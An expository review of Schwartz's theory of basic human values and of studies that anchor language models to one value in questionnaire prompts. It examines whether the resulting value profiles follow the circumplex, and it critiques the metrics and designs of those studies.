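# Anchoring a language model to one Schwartz value: does the rest of its value profile follow the circle?

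## Schwartz's circle of values and what it predicts when one value is raised

The theory of basic human values, from social psychology, describes what people find important in life and how those priorities relate to each other. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992. He arranged the values in a circle, or circumplex, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Since 2024, researchers have also tested the theory on large language models by telling a model to answer a questionnaire as a person who prizes one value ("value anchoring") and checking whether its scores on the other values follow the circle. Schwartz claimed less about the shape of that pattern than the formulas now in use suggest.

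### Ten values, then nineteen

In Schwartz's theory, a basic value is a broad goal that guides a person across situations and matters more to some people than to others. Schwartz distinguishes ten in *Basic Human Values*. The table lists them in order around the circle, with number 10 next to number 1. The last column gives the narrower values into which he and his colleagues later split some of them.

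| No. | Basic value | Goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| 2 | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | – |
| 3 | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | – |
| 4 | Achievement | Success by social standards | – |
| 5 | Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| 6 | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
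| 7 | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| 8 | Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | – |
| 9 | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| 10 | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The order of the values reflects how compatible they are when someone acts on two at once. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence lie far apart. Personal success also strengthens one's authority over others, so achievement and power lie side by side. Schwartz summarizes the circle in two dimensions, with a higher-order value at each end. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement, power) opposes self-transcendence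 (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Tradition and conformity share a single wedge in the ten-value drawing, with tradition on the outside, so the ten values fill only nine directions on the circle. Both values involve subordinating oneself to the expectations of others, though conformity concerns parents, teachers and bosses, while tradition concerns customs and religious ideas. Counting steps around the circle requires separating the two, as the table does.

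Schwartz always regarded the boundaries between values as somewhat arbitrary, like those between colours on a colour wheel. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into nineteen values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. Besides the narrower values in the table, they added face (protecting one's public image), between power and security, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence. They tested the new version on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The nineteen values were largely distinguishable, but benevolence and universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples, apart from universalism–tolerance in three of them. The order used later for the nineteen values puts benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to humility. So the distance between two values depends partly on which version of the circle a researcher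 uses.

### From a questionnaire to a value profile

Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to language models in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*. Their example item, for benevolence–caring, describes somebody who thinks it important to look after the people close to them. The answers run from 1, for no resemblance at all, to 6, for a very strong one, and a 3 means "a little like me". Only the two lowest answers express dissimilarity. Schwartz made the scale lopsided on purpose, because calling values important is socially desirable and answers therefore cluster towards the upper end. The older PVQ-40 has 40 items and yields scores for the ten values, while the PVQ-RR has 57 items, three for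 each of the nineteen values. A value profile is the full set of scores from one completed questionnaire.

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. Researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average answer from each of their value scores. A person who averages 4.5 and gives benevolence a 5 ends up at +0.5, and so does a person who averages 3.5 and gives it a 4. The centred scores measure the relative priority of each value, which is what the theory is about.

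Centred scores on the PVQ-RR must add up to zero, so one cannot rise unless others fall. A respondent might answer 4 to all 57 items and, a year later, answer 6 to the three power–dominance items and 4 to the rest. Her average rises from 4 to 4.11, so her centred score for power–dominance rises from 0 to 1.89 and each of the other eighteen falls from 0 to −0.11, although she has not changed her answers about those values. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* bases its analysis on raw scores because centred scores depend on one another in this way. For the same reason, a general drop in the other values is not evidence for the circle. The evidence has to come from differences among them, with values near the raised one dropping less than far ones, or rising.

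### Distance around the circle and the cosine

To make "near" and "far" exact, number the values from 1 to *n* in their circular order. The circular distance between value *i* and value *j* is the number of steps along the shorter arc:

*d* = min(|*i* − *j*|, *n* − |*i* − *j*|)

With ten values numbered around the circle, power (5) and stimulation (2) are three steps apart. Self-direction (1) and universalism (10) are next to each other, so *d* = 1 even though their numbers differ by nine. The greatest possible distance is five. With nineteen values, the greatest distance is nine. Yeste and Rosso (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Labels* that no value in the nineteen-value circle has an exact opposite, because 19 is odd.

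The idealised prediction for a profile in which one value has gone up is a cosine wave:

score(*d*) = *m* + *A* · cos(2π*d*/*n*)

Here *m* is the average score and *A* the strength of the effect. The cosine comes from simple geometry. Think of each value as an arrow from the centre of the circle to its place on the rim, and of a person who prizes one value as pointing along that arrow. How far another value's arrow goes in the same direction is the cosine of the angle between the two, and *d* steps out of *n* make an angle of 2π*d*/*n*. For power, with ten values, *m* = 0 and *A* = 1, the formula gives:

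| Steps from power | Values | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power | +1.00 |
| 1 | Achievement, security | +0.81 |
| 2 | Hedonism, conformity | +0.31 |
| 3 | Stimulation, tradition | −0.31 |
| 4 | Self-direction, benevolence | −0.81 |
| 5 | Universalism | −1.00 |

Only part of this prediction comes from Schwartz, who stated it for variables outside the value system, such as voting. If voting for the left correlates most with universalism and least with security, its correlations with the remaining values should "decrease monotonically in both directions around the circle". Applied to a raised value, this means the effect on other values should decrease with each step towards the opposite side of the circle and increase with each step back. A straight-line decline, a cosine, and a steep drop that gradually levels off would all fit this prediction.

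Equal spacing is also an addition to Schwartz's theory. Schwartz and colleagues warn in a footnote that the distances between values may be unequal, and that values drawn opposite each other need not be the ones most strongly in conflict. This matters for the table, where self-direction comes out exactly as low as benevolence, although on Schwartz's two dimensions benevolence opposes power and self-direction belongs to the other axis. Yeste and Rosso, whose software detects values in written sentences, adopt even spacing as a modelling assumption and treat it as a soft bias, not a rule. The cosine has some empirical support. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) note in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that correlations between the ten values and other variables often follow a sine wave around the circle. The cosine is a sensible first approximation, and a mild departure from it would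 not count against Schwartz's theory.

The formula also leaves out that some values are more popular than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, report median centred scores of 0.79 for benevolence–caring and −1.40 for power–dominance. Someone with these scores whose power–dominance score rose by a whole point would still rank it well below caring. The cosine therefore describes changes from a baseline. It can also describe an average over many profiles in which each value is raised in turn, because all the values then count equally at each distance and their popularity averages into *m*.

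### Maps of correlations

Researchers usually test the circle on whole samples, using multidimensional scaling (MDS). MDS uses the correlations between values across respondents to draw a map, placing strongly correlated values close together.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns correlations between values into distances on a map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power and achievement correlate at 0.7, achievement and universalism at −0.2, and power and universalism at −0.5. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives distances of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5. Since 0.3 and 1.2 add up to 1.5, the three values fit on a line, with power at one end, achievement close to it and universalism at the other end. Nineteen values have 171 correlations between them, and no flat map can match all of these distances exactly, so the computer looks for the closest fit. The method does not force the values into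 a circle. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and Bilsky found the circular pattern when they applied an early relative of MDS to answers to an older questionnaire by Milton Rokeach.

The orientation and scale of an MDS map are arbitrary, so before comparing two maps, researchers shift, rotate and rescale one to fit the other as closely as possible. They then add up the squared distances between matching points to get the Procrustes disparity. If both maps are first scaled to the same overall size, the disparity runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1. A second map of the three values that is only larger or upside down has a disparity of 0. If achievement instead lies 1.2 from power and 0.3 from universalism, shifting, rotating and rescaling can't remove the difference, and the disparity is 0.38.

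Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the nineteen-value circle, with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR. They pooled the centred answers, weighting every group equally, and all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order on the resulting map. They then rotated each group's own map to the pooled one and measured the similarity with Tucker's phi, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.90 counts as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension of the map and 40 on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85, a clear misfit. Most of the samples were convenience samples, and humility had acceptable reliability in only four groups, so a stray position for humility means little. Rozen and colleagues compared their models with these human data.

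Other evidence fits the circle less neatly. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, a meta-analysis of 318 studies, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) sorted the countries into eight clusters, two of which clearly did not fit the circular structure. The broad oppositions between values are easier to find. In *The psychology of romantic relationships*, a study of mate preferences, people's scores on openness to change correlated at −0.67 with their scores on conservation, and self-transcendence correlated at −0.61 with self-enhancement.

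### Across people and within one person

All of this evidence compares different people. Those who rate power highly tend to rate universalism low, but this doesn't show how one person's other values change when they come to value power more. The correlations reflect only standing differences between people, so they could form a perfect circle even if nobody's values ever changed. The claim that raising one value moves the others needs evidence of change.

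Maio and colleagues tested for this pattern experimentally. They used Rokeach's value self-confrontation procedure, in which participants receive feedback that makes them dissatisfied with how far they hold a certain value, and respond by giving it more weight. Participants rated values from all four higher-order groups before and after feedback that targeted one group. Among the values that the feedback did not target, those compatible with the targeted ones rose in importance, opposing ones fell, and those at right angles did not change. This lack of change matches the cosine, which is zero a quarter of the way round the circle.

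Four further experiments in the same paper looked at behaviour. In one, Maio and colleagues primed participants with achievement values, bringing those values to mind without arguing for them. These participants did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less. Priming with benevolence had the reverse effect. This fits an opposition between the two values, though laboratory behaviour is quite different from a completed value profile.

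Change outside the laboratory seems to follow the same pattern. In four longitudinal studies, which differed in country, language, life situation and questionnaire, a rise in any one value went with slight rises in compatible values and with falls in conflicting ones. If change followed a cosine around the circle, the immediate neighbours of a raised value should gain 81 per cent as much as the value itself when there are ten values, and 95 per cent when there are nineteen. In people, the neighbours appear to gain less than that. The experiment used four broad groups of values, so it supports the contrast between compatible, unrelated and opposed values much better than it supports any step-by-step order.

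Experiments that raise each value in turn connect the two claims, because the differences between profiles then come from the raising itself. Suppose each of the *n* values is raised once and every profile follows the cosine exactly. For two values *d* steps apart, the product of their deviations from *m*, averaged over the *n* profiles, is (*A*²/2) · cos(2π*d*/*n*). Each value has a variance of *A*²/2, so the correlation is cos(2π*d*/*n*) and MDS must return a perfect circle.

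MDS can recover Schwartz's circle even from profiles in which no values conflict. Suppose that raising a value by one point raises its two neighbours by half a point each and leaves the other seven of the ten unchanged. These profiles have no opposition and no order among the distant values. Yet the correlations across the ten profiles would still depend only on distance around the circle, and the standard form of MDS would place the values evenly around a circle in the right order, with a Procrustes disparity of 0 from an ideal circle. Only the scores themselves, arranged by distance from the raised value, can rule out such profiles.

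## First attempts to steer questionnaire answers by naming a value, 2022 to 2024

Researchers first gave value questionnaires to language models without prompting them toward any value. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) cites 2022 work by Miotto and colleagues as an early example. In 2024, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues had four models complete the PVQ-RR ten times each. Compared with human norms, the models scored higher on universalism and self-direction and lower on power, achievement and security, according to the summary in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* (Hyland, Newsham and Prince, 2026).

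This pattern looks a lot like the circle, where universalism and self-direction are neighbours and the three low-scoring values sit together on the opposite side. But a model that had learned, one value at a time, which goals people approve of would produce the same profile. Ten scores from one profile can't separate these explanations, because they don't show whether the other values change when one does.

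Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help much, because the runs differ only through the model's random word choices. Hyland and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 300 times in each of several formats. They computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for one value vary together across runs, and took 0.60 as acceptable. When they sent each item in a separate prompt, the highest alpha among the 19 values was 0.13. With all 57 items in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values reached 0.60. Universalism–concern did not, because the model gave it the top rating almost every time, which left too little variation for its items to correlate.

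Hyland and colleagues also credit the 2024 study with recovering the circular order. But that study's forty profiles differed only between models and between repeated runs, so they cannot show how the other values change when one rises.

Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, put single values into their prompts but collected short texts rather than ratings. Each prompt consisted of "Elaborate on:" followed by a PVQ-RR item, a definition of a value or just its name. They ran each prompt five times, which produced 475 texts, and counted words from a dictionary of 1,068 value-related terms ("caution" and "danger", for example, count towards security). The texts mostly kept to the value in the prompt, with some mixing among socially oriented values. ChatGPT therefore already linked the values to the right vocabulary in 2023, but these texts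 don't show whether it could predict how a person who prizes security would rate power.

### Value injection

Kang and colleagues specified all ten values at once. They wanted to predict opinions, on the theory that a model with a group's value profile might also reproduce that group's views. To get realistic profiles, they sorted 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey into 100 clusters and averaged each one, then added the average profile of each of the 28 countries. They trained a separate version of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, for each of the 128 profiles, a method they call value injection.

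The training has two parts. In argument generation, the model learns to write "I would say" before arguments that suit the profile and "I would not say" before the others. An argument suits the profile if every value it expresses scores at least a set threshold. In question answering, the model learns to rate arguments on the six-point PVQ scale, and the correct rating is the profile's score for a value that the argument expresses. A score of 5.2 becomes a 5 in 80 per cent of cases and a 6 in the rest.

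Kang and colleagues then had the models answer the PVQ and compared their scores with the target profile. They measured error as the average squared difference after rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, prompt with the ten scores | 0.196 |
| LLaMA-7B, prompt with scores and definitions | 0.189 |
| ChatGPT, prompt with scores and definitions | 0.146 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on argument generation only | 0.182 |
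| LLaMA-7B, trained on question answering only | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on both | 0.034 |

Prompting with ten numbers clearly didn't work on these models. If 0 and 1 stand for the ends of the six-point scale, an error of 0.196 means a typical miss of 2.2 points. Kang and colleagues give one example of a target profile, with scores between 2.1 and 4.2. A model that scored 3.5 on every value would have an error of only 0.033 on that profile, about as low as the full method's average. Giving every value the same score may work less well for other profiles.

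Training on both tasks also helped with the original aim. On survey questions about political, social and other issues, the trained models had an error of 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for the baselines. But none of these results test the circle, because the target contained all ten scores and even a perfect match would only show that the model had reproduced them. A test of whether raising tradition lowers stimulation would have to specify tradition and leave stimulation open.

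### Moore and colleagues' steerability test

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) specified one value at a time in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* and reported a negative result. Most of their paper, first released in July 2024, examines whether models answer controversial questions consistently. In a short separate test, they added the name of a value to items from the PVQ-21, a 21-item version of the questionnaire. One item describes a woman who likes to think up new ideas and do things in her own way. They put the sentence "Answer according to the value of self-direction" before this item, and the model had to choose between "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me".

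They then swapped in the names of other values and compared the effects. They reasoned that if a model can be steered, naming "self-direction" should influence this item more than naming "universalism" does. They ran each prompt once at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, and recorded the probability of each answer.

The paper as a whole covers Llama 2, Llama 3, Yi, Command R, a Japanese model from StabilityAI and GPT-4o. The July version left out open models with fewer than 34 billion parameters, and a later revision added Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The conclusion about steering was the same in both versions. For the Chinese and German versions of the test, Moore and colleagues single out GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

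Moore and colleagues ranked the matching value's effect from 0 (every other value had more influence) to 11 (the matching value had the most). Random ranks would average 5.5. The paper gives the number of values as 12 here and 11 elsewhere, although the PVQ-21 measures ten. They expected the ranks to cluster at 11, but the ranks did not. According to their main text, unrelated values influenced the English answers more than the matching ones did. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were slightly more steerable in Chinese and German, but no model did much better than chance. Moore and colleagues concluded that the models were not steerable to Schwartz's values.

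Their reason for expecting an 11 is weak. They write that Schwartz's values came from applying exactly this procedure to people, but his respondents described themselves without being told which value to answer by. The circle also predicts two large effects: naming the value that an item measures should move the answer towards "like me", and naming the opposite value should move it towards "not like me".

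### What the formula does with opposite values

Whether the test can cope with this depends on how it measures influence. The appendix defines the steerability of an item by value *v* as

*S*(*v*) = *p*(*c′* | *v*) − *p*(*c′* | no value)

where *c′* is the answer that the model gives when *v* is in the prompt. The score can be negative, but its sign has nothing to do with agreement. It is positive whenever the value makes the model's final answer more likely than it was before, whichever answer that is.

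A hypothetical model that follows the circle perfectly answers "like me" to the self-direction item with a probability of 0.80 when the prompt names no value. Naming a value shifts the log-odds of "like me" (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by three times the cosine of that value's angle from self-direction on the circle.

| Value in the prompt | Steps from self-direction | Probability of "like me" | Change in that probability | *S* |
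|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0 | 0.99 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Stimulation, universalism | 1 | 0.98 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Hedonism, benevolence | 2 | 0.91 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Achievement, tradition | 3 | 0.61 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Power, conformity | 4 | 0.26 | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| Security | 5 | 0.17 | −0.63 | +0.63 |

The fourth column has the values in perfect circular order. In the last column, security ranks first and self-direction fourth, with power and conformity between them. Security, power and conformity change the answer to "not like me", which the formula counts as strong positive influence. Achievement and tradition push in the same direction but not far enough to change the answer, so they get negative scores. Ranking by absolute change would still put self-direction below the same three values.

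Part of the problem is that the answer starts at 0.80, so the matching value can raise it by at most 0.20, while an opposite value can lower it by up to 0.80. Doubling the shift in log-odds makes the ranking worse. Achievement and tradition then also flip the answer, and self-direction ranks above only four of the nine other values, compared with an average of 4.5 if the ranks were random. If the model starts at 0.20 instead, self-direction ranks first. The default profiles suggest that models start high on self-direction and universalism and low on power, so the formula should mislead most on self-direction and universalism items and least on power items.

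A middling rank could therefore mean either that the value names had no systematic effect or that they moved the answers in the order Schwartz's theory predicts. If the names had no effect, noise would put the matching value in the middle on average, so it would be odd to claim that unrelated values had more influence. Moore and colleagues group all the other values as "unrelated", so readers cannot tell from a rank whether the values ahead of the matching one were its opposites.

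This doesn't make the negative result a positive one. A model that followed the circle should still do very well on power items if it rejects them by default, so a rank near chance there would be real evidence against steering. Sorting the signed change in the probability of "like me" by circular distance would settle the question. Moore and colleagues write that models may encode values in a way the test didn't measure, and they call for more work on steering with single words.

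### A bare name or a description

The prompt may also have given the model too little information. "Answer according to the value of self-direction" names the value but doesn't describe a person who prizes it, and a model could take it as an instruction to judge how self-directed the woman in the item is. Several of the names are also technical terms. Most people wouldn't call caring about strangers and nature "universalism", for example.

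Hyland and colleagues added a description to the value's name, telling GPT-4o-mini to answer as a person with that value and three matching traits, which for self-direction were freedom, creativity and independence. They took the traits from Schwartz's lists where they could and filled the gaps with related words from WordNet, a lexical database. Each prompt contained the whole PVQ-RR, and the model completed it 300 times for each of the ten values. Its scores on the anchored value were always higher than those of a "neutral individual", and always lower when the traits negated the value.

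The weakest of these increases, for universalism–tolerance, had a *t*-value of 19.8, against a significance threshold of about 3.1. Runs of the same prompt vary little, which inflates *t*, so the result is better evidence that the increase was reliable than that it was large. An increase also doesn't guarantee a high priority. When security was the anchored value, the centred score for societal security rose but was still below the human median.

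The three traits may not explain the difference from Moore and colleagues' result, because almost everything else changed as well. GPT-4o-mini had six answers to choose from instead of two, it saw all the items together, as the models did in Rozen and colleagues' experiment, and the analysis used signed scores. Kang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the description, since they prompted the same model with and without definitions. The definitions barely reduced the error, but LLaMA-7B had to match ten numbers at once and failed with or without them. None of these teams gave one chat model the same questionnaire first with a bare name and then with a description. The bare name may well have been the weak point in Moore and colleagues' prompt, but their formula could have hidden a steering effect even if the name had worked.

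## The value anchoring experiment of 2024 and the value structure it produced

In July 2024, the month Moore and colleagues released their negative result, Rozen and colleagues posted an experiment with the opposite result. They described each value instead of only naming it, offered the full six-point scale, and analyzed the scores on all nineteen values together. They wanted to know whether the answers from one conversation with a model could come from one person, and whether the answers from many conversations could come from a population. The first version of the paper covered GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and the final version, from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, covers six models.

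### The anchor sentence

Every prompt begins with the questionnaire's instructions and a request to leave out reasoning. For value anchoring, Rozen and colleagues add the words "Answer as a person that is" and a short description of one value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution" for universalism–nature. All 57 items of the PVQ-RR are in the same prompt, so each rating can depend on the earlier ones.

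The descriptions come from a different questionnaire, so that the prompt does not simply repeat the PVQ-RR items. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019) developed this forced-choice questionnaire in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. It makes respondents choose between values instead of rating each one separately. Some wording still overlaps; for example, the anchor for conformity–interpersonal is about never upsetting or annoying others, and one PVQ-RR item for that value is about never annoying anyone.

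Some of the phrases also fit the sentence badly. "A person that is living in a safe and stable society" describes a person's circumstances, and someone who takes safety for granted might not value it much. The model has to infer that the phrase stands for a priority.

The paper's appendix lists twenty anchors, although the PVQ-RR measures nineteen values. The extra anchor is "caring for the welfare of animals", which the PVQ-RR doesn't score. Lee and colleagues had proposed animal welfare as a new value and found support for it in three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people. Rozen and colleagues mention nineteen anchor conditions in one analysis and don't report how they divided the 300 runs of the anchored prompt. The runs divide equally among twenty anchors (fifteen each) but not among nineteen. If they included animal welfare, about one profile in twenty came from an anchor with no place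 of its own on the circle, which should make little difference to the correlations.

The two power values look swapped in the same list. It describes power–dominance as "having the power that money and possessions can bring" and power–resources as "having the authority to get others to do what you want". *Unifying work values*, a paper that applies Schwartz's circle to what people want from their jobs, uses the labels the other way round. In that paper, power–resources concerns control of material and social resources, with items about being wealthy and owning expensive things, while dominance means control over people.

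If the swap is only a slip in the appendix, it doesn't affect the results. If it was also in the data, the map of correlations would still be the same, because it is calculated from the scores regardless of which anchor produced them. An analysis that sorts scores by distance from the anchor would change only slightly, since the two power values are neighbours and each distance would be off by at most one step.

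In the appendix, one of the three example items for power–dominance describes a man who wants recognition and admiration for his abilities, which sounds more like achievement. The paper's other example items begin with "It is important to him", but none of these three does. They may be loose paraphrases. If the models were given this wording, their questionnaire differed slightly from the one the human respondents completed.

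### Four other prompts

Rozen and colleagues compared value anchoring with four other prompts. Three of these also give the model a persona, an imagined person to answer as.

| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions | Different versions in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 1 |
| Value anchor | Description of one value | 19 or 20 |
| Demographic | Random age, gender, occupation and hobby | Up to 300 |
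| Generated persona | Two or three sentences written by the model | Up to 300 |
| Names | Title and surname | 300 |

The occupations in the demographic prompt come from the World Values Survey, and the hobbies come from a test used in occupational therapy. For example, a model might be asked to answer as a 43-year-old man who does unskilled work and enjoys preparing a hot drink. For the generated personas, the model first wrote a short character sketch. One of Gemini's describes Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves her friends and family and is "always up for a challenge". The surnames represent five ethnic groups, with sixty combinations of title and name for each group.

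The six models were GPT-4 (March 2023 version), Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion). Each answered every prompt 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at temperature 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of words. This produced about 18,000 questionnaires. Rozen and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and PaLM 2, and describe the results as qualitatively similar.

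### Value rankings

Rozen and colleagues first compared how models and people rank the values. For each model and prompt, they averaged the centred scores over all runs, ranked the nineteen values, and compared the result with the human ranking from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With value anchoring, the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. To check the human data, they also compared the human ranking with one from the European Social Survey, which uses representative samples but measures only ten values. That correlation was 0.79, so the anchored models' rankings matched the human benchmark about as closely as the ranking from another human survey did.

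Anchoring explains little of the agreement with people's value rankings, since many combinations of model and prompt had correlations above 0.8, including some without an anchor. The clear failure was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, for which Rozen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.29 at 0.7. It ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first.

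There is no strong reason to expect anchoring to improve the average ranking. If each value is the anchor equally often, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out, and the average mostly reflects how the model ranks the values without an anchor. At temperature 0, power–dominance still came last in five of the six models and second to last in Gemini, even though the model was instructed to prize power in some of the runs.

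A model can rank values much as people do even when its answers barely differ between personas. When GPT-4 answered under 300 different names at temperature 0, six values each averaged 0.66: both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, universalism–concern and universalism–tolerance. GPT-4 probably gave nearly all of these items the same rating, whatever the name. People rank these six values highest, so GPT-4's ranking looks humanlike. But when a value's score hardly changes from run to run, we can't learn much about how it relates to other values.

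### The map of correlations

Only the second comparison concerns the circular arrangement of values. Rozen and colleagues treated the 300 runs of a prompt as 300 respondents, drew an MDS map from them and computed the Procrustes disparity between this map and the human one. Each cell in the table gives the disparity at temperature 0, then at 0.7. Lower values mean the two maps are more alike.

| Model | Value anchor | Basic | Demographic | Generated persona | Names |
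|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
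| Gemma 2 27B | 0.16 / 0.17 | – / 0.64 | – / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

For Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperature 0, value anchoring lowers the disparity to 0.11, compared with 0.87 for the basic prompt and 0.71 for the prompt with names. Two maps of nineteen randomly scattered points would have an average disparity of about 0.92, so with the basic prompt at temperature 0, the maps of both GPT-4 and Gemini match the human map about as badly as random ones.

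One would expect poor results from the basic prompt, since its runs contain no differences between personas, only noise. In the 2024 version of the paper, Rozen and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, with the same minimum of 0.60 that Hyland and colleagues used. With the basic prompt, alpha averaged about zero for both models at temperature 0.7. If the items for one value don't vary together, its correlations with other values mean little. At temperature 0, GPT-4's alpha was also too low with demographic details (0.54) and names (0.45). Value anchoring gave the most consistent answers.

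Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored maps and the human map. These look like separate evidence but are probably the disparities in another form. If both maps have the same overall size before the fitting, the correlation between them afterwards is

*r* = √(1 − disparity)

The anchored disparities range from 0.10 to 0.23, which gives correlations of 0.95 to 0.88, almost exactly the published range. By the same formula, GPT-4 with generated personas and no anchor has a correlation of 0.87.

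Rozen and colleagues write that anchoring "consistently" produces a better fit than the other prompts. It has the lowest disparity in ten of the twelve rows of results (six models at two temperatures), though sometimes by a small margin. For GPT-4 at temperature 0.7, it ties with generated personas at 0.22. For Gemma 2 27B at the same temperature, demographic details do better, with a disparity of 0.15 against 0.17 for anchoring.

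A gap of 0.02 is too small to show that demographic details work better for that model. Rozen and colleagues give no margins of error for the disparities, and some disparities change a lot between temperatures. Gemma 2 9B's, for example, went from 0.23 to 0.12 with the same kind of names. The anchored results are much steadier, with none of the six models changing by more than 0.02. It's fair to conclude that anchoring was the most reliable of the five prompts, and far better than the others for Gemini and the smaller Llama model. Rozen and colleagues also give no disparities between human groups, so it's hard to say whether 0.11 is as small as the disparity between two countries' maps.

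Rozen and colleagues got similar results when they presented the items one after another to the two Llama models. The anchored disparity stayed at about 0.18 for the small model and rose from 0.10 to 0.14 for the large one. However, for both models, the published figures for three of the four prompts in this test are identical to two decimals at both temperatures. Separate runs would be unlikely to match this closely, so these numbers call for some caution.

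### A population that the researchers designed

Correlations between values in the anchored runs depend on which anchors the researchers chose, whereas in a human survey they depend on how the respondents happen to differ. Rozen and colleagues used at least one anchor for every value on the circle, which helps to produce a circular map.

The correlation between two values depends on which values researchers choose as anchors. If a model's profiles followed the cosine exactly on the ten-value circle, anchoring each value once would give a correlation of 0.31 between self-direction and benevolence, which are two steps apart. Anchoring only achievement, power, benevolence and universalism would raise the correlation to 0.86, even though the model would respond to each anchor exactly as before. The correlation would rise because these four anchors lie near the ends of one axis, from self-enhancement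 to self-transcendence, and self-direction and benevolence are both closer to the self-transcendence end.

The design alone can't produce the circle, though. If a model raised only the anchored value and left the other eighteen alone, every pair of values would have the same correlation, −0.06, and the map would contain no circular order. The order in the real maps must come from how each anchor changed the other values, which Rozen and colleagues examine separately by averaging the scores around the anchor. The experiment therefore shows that the models linked related values, but not that they would produce the same correlations for a population in which the values weren't assigned in equal shares.

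This also makes the comparison between prompts somewhat unfair. A value anchor changes the very values that the questionnaire measures, while a surname or a hobby may hardly affect a persona's values. A poor map for the names prompt could mean that the model gives its personas incoherent values, or that it gives them all nearly the same values. GPT-4's six identical averages suggest the second explanation for that model. Generated personas may have a related problem, because if most of them are as pleasant as Emily, few will care about dominating others. A fairer test of these prompts would first measure how much the personas' values differ, then check whether the differences follow the circle.

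### How many different profiles are in 300 runs

The 300 runs of the names prompt use 300 different names, while the 300 runs of the anchored prompt use at most twenty different anchor sentences, so each sentence appears about fifteen times. At temperature 0, those fifteen runs may be nearly identical.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs, but for at least some models it comes close. In the 2024 version, Rozen and colleagues report that with the basic prompt at temperature 0, Gemini Pro gave the same answer in every run to 50 of the 57 items (87.72 per cent) and varied only negligibly on the other seven. Gemma 2 27B later showed no variation at all on some values, so its correlations could not be computed. GPT-4, by contrast, gave the same answer in every run to only one item.

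The questionnaire has male and female versions, so the twenty anchors give at most forty different prompts. If Gemini behaves with an anchor as it does without one, its 300 profiles at temperature 0 include at most about forty different ones, and probably fewer that differ meaningfully. Raising the temperature makes the repeated profiles less alike, but they still vary around the same twenty descriptions. This may be why the anchored disparities barely change between the two temperatures.

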